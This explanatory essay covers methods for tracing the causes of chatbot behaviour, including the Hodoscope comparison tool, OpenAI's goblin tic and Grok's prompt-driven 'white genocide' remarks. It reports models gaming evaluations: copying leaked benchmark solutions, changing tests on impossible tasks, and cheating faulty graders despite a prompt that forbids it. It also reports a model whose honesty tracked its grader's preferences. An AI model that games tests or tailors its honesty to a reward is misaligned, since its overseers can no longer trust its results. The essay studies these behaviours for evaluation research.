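Here K is the number of groups, and the sum covers every group h other than g. Suppose there are four models, and around one point the first has a density of 0.08 and the others have 0.00, 0.01 and 0.02. The average of the others is 0.01, so the difference for the first model is 0.07, and the map shows the area in red. If all four had a density of 0.08, the difference would be zero and the area wouldn't stand out, however bad the actions there were.

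The tool also suggests an order for reading the actions. It favors those in areas with a large difference and those far from actions already on the list, so that a reviewer doesn't read 20 versions of the same thing.

Zhong and colleagues first applied Hodoscope to 15 models on the same coding tasks, from a benchmark called Commit0. One cluster stood out for MiniMax-M2.5, which had been copying reference solutions that the benchmark's designers had accidentally left accessible. After the maintainers fixed this, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each. Because all the models had the same tasks, differences in tasks can't explain why the behavior was so much more common in one of them.

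In another test, the researchers kept the model the same and changed the tasks. They compared GPT-5 on ordinary coding tasks with GPT-5 on versions that an agent can pass only by cheating, such as by changing the tests. The clusters that stood out showed what these tasks elicit from GPT-5, so they are user-driven under the definitions used for chatbots. In a third test, the researchers compared the coding model iQuest with four other models on the benchmark SWE-bench and found a known form of cheating by iQuest.

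Zhong and colleagues measured how much work Hodoscope saves by counting the actions a reviewer would have to read before finding the first clear case of cheating. They also removed parts of the tool to see which mattered.

| Average position of the first clear case | Commit0 | Impossible tasks | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tool | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
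| Without any use of density | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

The full tool reduced the work by a factor of 6 on Commit0, about 10 on SWE-bench and 23 on the impossible tasks, compared with reading actions in random order. Removing the summaries hurt most on SWE-bench, where the tool then did no better than random order. Replacing the language models with older, cheaper ones made little difference.

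The tool is built around comparing groups, but the comparison clearly helped in only one of the three tests. On Commit0 and SWE-bench, the tool did almost as well without the comparison, by picking actions from the densest areas of the group under review, because the agents repeated the same trick often enough to form a dense cluster. On the impossible tasks, the result without the comparison varied widely between runs, so the size of the comparison's advantage is uncertain. These figures also rely on fixed rules to recognize cheating, whereas a human reviewer might miss a case or need longer to understand it.

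Hodoscope doesn't test whether a difference is statistically significant, and Zhong and colleagues present the map only as a guide to where to look. Hodoscope can miss behavior that occurs in a single run or that every group shares. A distinctive cluster isn't necessarily misbehavior, because one model may simply find errors in a different way.

The tool's results would be harder to interpret on ordinary logs from two companies' agents. If one company's customers mostly build websites and the other's mostly analyze data, the map would highlight that difference. Leaving out file names hides which project an agent worked on, but not the kind of work. To find out whether a distinctive cluster comes from the model, researchers would have to give the tasks behind it to the other company's agent and see whether it acts the same way.

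## If the user is not the cause, is it the instructions, the training or the product?

Replaying users' messages, or giving two models the same tasks, can rule out the users as the cause of a pattern. That still leaves the system prompt, the model's training and the rest of the product, such as memory and tools, as possible causes. A company can edit a system prompt in minutes, but it may have to train a new model to remove a behavior learned in training. That behavior will also appear wherever the company deploys the model.

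### OpenAI's goblins

In 2025, ChatGPT began using goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors in answers that had nothing to do with them. For example, it might call a stubborn bug in a program a "little goblin". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April, explains how the company traced the cause.

After the release of GPT-5.1 in November, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI's staff started checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Clustering conversations by request would probably have missed this, because a metaphor can turn up in an answer on any subject. The staff found it by counting words that the researcher already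 suspected.

OpenAI didn't consider the rise alarming at the time. Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, and a second analysis found the first clue to their origin. ChatGPT let users choose a "personality", which added a passage to the system prompt. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

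Dividing the share of mentions by the share of responses gives 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7 for Nerdy responses and 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.34 for all others. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response under the Nerdy setting. But a third of the mentions still came from responses under other settings, so the Nerdy setting couldn't be the whole explanation.

### Fashion, taste or instructions

An internet trend could have caused the rise if people had mentioned goblins to ChatGPT and the model had repeated the word. OpenAI rejected this explanation because a broad trend would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT. That argument is good against a trend among all users, but weaker against a trend within one community. People who choose a personality called Nerdy may be unusually fond of fantasy games, and they might have talked about goblins more than other users, regardless of what the model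 wrote.

Users who chose the Nerdy setting would need a very strong taste for goblins to produce a 78-fold difference. If the model mentioned goblins only when the user did, and ordinary users did so in one message in 2,000, those with the Nerdy setting would have to do so in about one in 26. An analyst could check this in the logs by counting only the goblins the model mentioned first, but OpenAI doesn't report that count.

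The Nerdy passage in the system prompt is a more likely cause. It described the model as a playful, nerdy mentor and instructed it to undercut pretension with playful language and to acknowledge the strangeness of the world. The published prompt doesn't mention goblins, but a model that follows it will probably use more whimsical metaphors. OpenAI says the prompt partly explains the habit.

Growth in the use of the Nerdy setting could even account for the first rise, so the 175% increase alone doesn't establish that the model had changed. With a 78-fold difference, total mentions are proportional to 1 + 77s, where s is the share of responses under the setting. If that share had grown from about 0.08% to 2.5%, mentions would have risen by about 175% without any change in the model. We can't say that this happened, because OpenAI hasn't published how the share changed and the 78-fold difference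 comes from its later analysis.

### Tests during training

OpenAI couldn't identify the cause from the logs, because models, settings and users had all changed over the same months, so it looked at how it had trained the models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several responses to a task, a reward signal scores each response, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. One of OpenAI's reward signals was meant to teach the Nerdy personality.

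OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The Nerdy signal stood out because it gave higher scores to the responses with those words in 76.2% of the datasets.

A signal with no bias for or against the words would favor them in about half of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 in favor. If the datasets were independent, an unbiased signal would favor the words in at least 16 of 21 only about 1.3% of the time, and the same percentage would be even less likely with more datasets. The real chance of a false alarm is somewhat higher, because OpenAI picked out this signal for looking unusual.

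Responses with goblins may have been more playful throughout, and the signal may have rewarded that playfulness rather than the word "goblin". Researchers could test this by replacing the word with a plain one and scoring the response again. The effect on the model would be much the same either way, because training reinforces the whole response, including words that didn't affect the score.

OpenAI also doesn't explain why the signal favored creatures. According to Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*, some users had been noticing them since at least April 2025, well before GPT-5.1, so the signal may have strengthened a habit the model already had.

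The Nerdy signal applied only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, so it didn't directly explain the goblins elsewhere. To find out whether they were spreading beyond that prompt, OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins and gremlins during training, with the Nerdy prompt and without it. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. This is strong evidence against both users and instructions as the main cause, because training samples don't depend on which customers chose the setting, and an instruction can't explain a rise in samples that didn't contain it.

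The result is weaker evidence that the Nerdy signal caused the rise in both places, because another reward signal could also have favored the words. To check, OpenAI would have to train a second copy of the model without the Nerdy signal, which would be expensive. OpenAI concludes only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the Nerdy training.

### How a habit outlives its setting

OpenAI also describes how the habit could pass from one model to the next. The reward had made creatures more common in the model's responses. OpenAI reused such responses in supervised fine-tuning, a stage of training in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and this made the habit stronger.

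A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. OpenAI then found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A word count alone would not separate the tics from the legitimate uses, so someone has to check whether the conversation gave the model a reason to mention the creature.

Two changes to the product served as further tests. In mid-March, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less often. The model had not changed, and presumably most of its users had not either. If the users' taste for fantasy had been the cause, goblins would have stayed common. The drop therefore points to the Nerdy prompt as the reason goblins were so common under that setting.

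The habit persisted in GPT-5.5 without the prompt. OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with this model, yet the model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, because its training had started before the company found the cause. According to *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the operators of the comparison site Chatbot Arena reported the same habit in their own traffic. They had given GPT-5.5 no instruction about gremlins.

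The LessWrong post appeared shortly before OpenAI's explanation, and its author's tests led to the wrong conclusion. The author ran a few prompts ten times each on five GPT models. When asked for a creature whose name starts with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. When asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, the five models mentioned goblins in two of 50 answers. The author concluded that training probably wasn't the cause and leaned towards explaining the goblins as a weak state that coding personas sometimes brought out.

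Ten answers per model are too few to rule out an uncommon habit. If a model mentions goblins in 1% of its answers, ten answers will contain none about 90% of the time. The prompts also asked for an animal's name, which doesn't call for a metaphor, whereas OpenAI had found goblins as metaphors in ordinary answers.

According to a comment below the post, a user asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humor, and it mentioned goblins. After the user said they liked this, goblins appeared in every other turn. The habit came from training, but how often people saw it depended partly on what they said to the model.

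### Experiments with goblins in small models

Outside researchers have since reproduced part of what happened. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on answers that mention goblins. They used a single system prompt in each training run, then counted mentions of goblins under other system prompts.

How far the habit of mentioning goblins spread depended on the training prompt. When the training prompt was taken from the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit mostly stayed there, and goblins were 62 percentage points more common under that prompt than under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely, with Llama mentioning goblins in 60% of answers under that prompt and 51% under others.

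Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a default persona, the helpful assistant that a model plays without special instructions, which also influences the roles it plays under other prompts. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. The further a prompt moved it, the less the habit spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

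By this account, goblins rewarded under the Nerdy prompt should have stayed mostly under that prompt. But the researchers also found that they could make them spread by training the model on goblin answers first without a system prompt, and then again under a particular prompt.

| Answers that mention goblins | Under the prompt used in training | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Training under one prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
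| Earlier training without a system prompt, then under one prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Reusing goblin answers as general training examples may have had a similar effect at OpenAI. The comparison is only suggestive, because these models learned by imitating answers that all contained a goblin, while OpenAI's reward only raised the scores of some responses. Reinforcement learning may spread habits more easily than imitation does. When the researchers used it to train Qwen on coding problems with a faulty scoring system, the model learned to cheat in about 50% of its solutions, and in 54% under a prompt that forbade cheating.

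### Grok and "white genocide"

A year before OpenAI published its goblin investigation, another chatbot brought up an unrelated subject for a different reason. On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began telling users of the social network X about "white genocide" in South Africa, which NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) calls a false claim. It did this after a user asked it to confirm baseball player Max Scherzer's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, and after a baseball podcast asked for a different player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025).

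Grok brought up South African politics in reply to a question about a baseball salary, so ruling out the users didn't require a replay or a matched comparison. But the replies alone weren't enough to tell whether the cause was Grok's training or its instructions. The timing suggests the instructions, because the remarks stopped within a few hours, and training a model on new material and then undoing the effect would normally take longer.

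xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt on X at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), the company said it had reversed the change and that whoever made it had got around its review process.

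This explanation is credible, but it depends on xAI's own account. A brief switch to another version of the model could have produced the same timing, and only xAI had the records to rule that out. It is harder to check that the change was unauthorized than that a prompt was responsible, and Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* noted that xAI's statement did not say who made the change. xAI could test the mechanism directly by asking the same model the same questions with and without the added instruction.

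If xAI is right, the remarks started and stopped with an instruction in Grok's prompt, so they are not evidence that Grok was disposed to talk about "white genocide". Grok may instead have been disposed to follow its operator's instructions even when they were irrelevant to the user's question. Another model with the same prompt might have raised the subject only in conversations about South Africa. Replaying the conversations with that prompt on both models would then show a difference between them, even though the prompt caused the remarks.

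Confirming the cause of one behavior doesn't establish the cause of others that appear around the same time. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok had also questioned the historical consensus on the number of people killed in the Holocaust. xAI hadn't clarified whether the same prompt change was responsible.

The company had blamed an unauthorized prompt change for an incident that February. In July it removed a directive after Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that changes to Grok seemed to have encouraged toxic replies. He also said he wasn't surprised, because developers first train such models on unfiltered text from the internet. In his view, both the instructions and the training contributed.

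### When instructions hide a disposition

Zhao and colleagues measured how instructions and training combine. They trained one copy of Qwen to accept harmful requests and left another unchanged, then tested both with no system prompt, with a prompt to refuse harmful requests, and with a prompt to accept everything.

| Harmful requests accepted | No system prompt | Prompt to refuse them | Prompt to accept everything |
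|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 0% | 0% | 76.1% |
| Model trained to accept them | 100% | 26.2% | 100% |

Suppose one company deploys the unchanged model with the prompt to accept everything, and another deploys the retrained model with the prompt to refuse. In their logs, the first model accepts 76% of harmful requests and the second accepts 26%. An analyst who didn't know about the prompts would conclude that the second model was safer, even though its training had made it accept every harmful request by default.

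An instruction can work against a learned habit, as in OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Because GPT-5.5 had learned to talk about goblins, OpenAI added an instruction never to mention them, or several other creatures, unless they were clearly relevant to the user's request. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the full sentence, which according to Gizmodo appeared twice in the prompt. The habit would look weaker in Codex's logs after this change than it really was. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so users could see the difference.

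### From pattern to disposition to goal

Discussions of odd behavior often conflate three claims. The first is that the model, not its users, produces the pattern. The second is that training gave the model a lasting disposition to behave this way. The third and strongest is that the model behaves this way because it expects to achieve a goal by doing so.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Goblins | Grok in May 2025 |
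|---|---|---|---|
| The model produces the pattern | It appears after unrelated requests, or its rate differs between models given the same requests | The rate rose in training samples | Grok raised the subject in answers about baseball |
| The pattern is a trained disposition | It grows during training and persists without the instruction | It spread beyond the Nerdy prompt and continued in GPT-5.5 | It stopped after xAI reversed the prompt change |
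| The disposition serves a goal | It changes when the model's beliefs about how to reach the goal change | None reported | None reported |

A habit that training rewarded is easy to mistake for something the model does to get the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a well-known example from a video game, in which researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program had only learned to run to the right, but this looked the same as seeking the coin, and researchers would have to move the coin to tell the two apart.

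For a language model, the equivalent is to change what it believes about the reward. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, trained two copies of the same model on invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. One set of documents described graders that reward a certain style of computer code, while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. The other set reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks and compared how often they used the style:

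grader gap = rate when the grader favors the style − rate when the grader opposes it

If one copy used the style in 80% of its programs and the other in 30%, the 50-point gap would mean that the model followed the grader's preference over the other authority's. If the model used the style only out of habit, both copies would use it equally often and the gap would be zero. The test uses two opposing authorities because documents that praise a style might increase its use just by drawing attention to it.

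The researchers tested several stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The grader gap grew over the run, while gaps between other authorities stayed close to zero. In some tests late in the run, the model's honesty also depended on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. These results are good evidence that training can produce behavior that follows what the model believes its grader wants. They don't show whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and the researchers' definition covers both.

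They also point out that a model can cheat for reward out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without considering the reward. Calculator hacking, the other habit that OpenAI traced to training, may be an example.

OpenAI's investigation of the goblins includes no test of this sort. To run one, researchers could train one copy of the model on documents saying that graders like goblins and OpenAI's leadership doesn't, and another copy on documents saying the opposite. If the first copy then mentioned goblins more often than the second, the habit would serve the goal of pleasing graders.

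The evidence so far suggests that the model mentioned goblins out of habit rather than to earn the Nerdy reward. OpenAI applied that reward only under the Nerdy prompt, so a model that used goblins to earn it, and could tell when it applied, should have kept them for that prompt. Instead, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. This isn't conclusive, because a model that couldn't tell when the reward applied might have used goblins everywhere.

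The LessWrong post quotes an X user's self-described random guess that goblins might be a safe way for the model to reason about its own tendency to cheat. If so, they should be most common in tasks that offer a chance to cheat, but OpenAI found them concentrated under a setting for playful conversation. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026), a study of automated testing for unwanted behavior, tests eight behaviors, with "goblin fixation" as a harmless control alongside serious ones such as racial bias.
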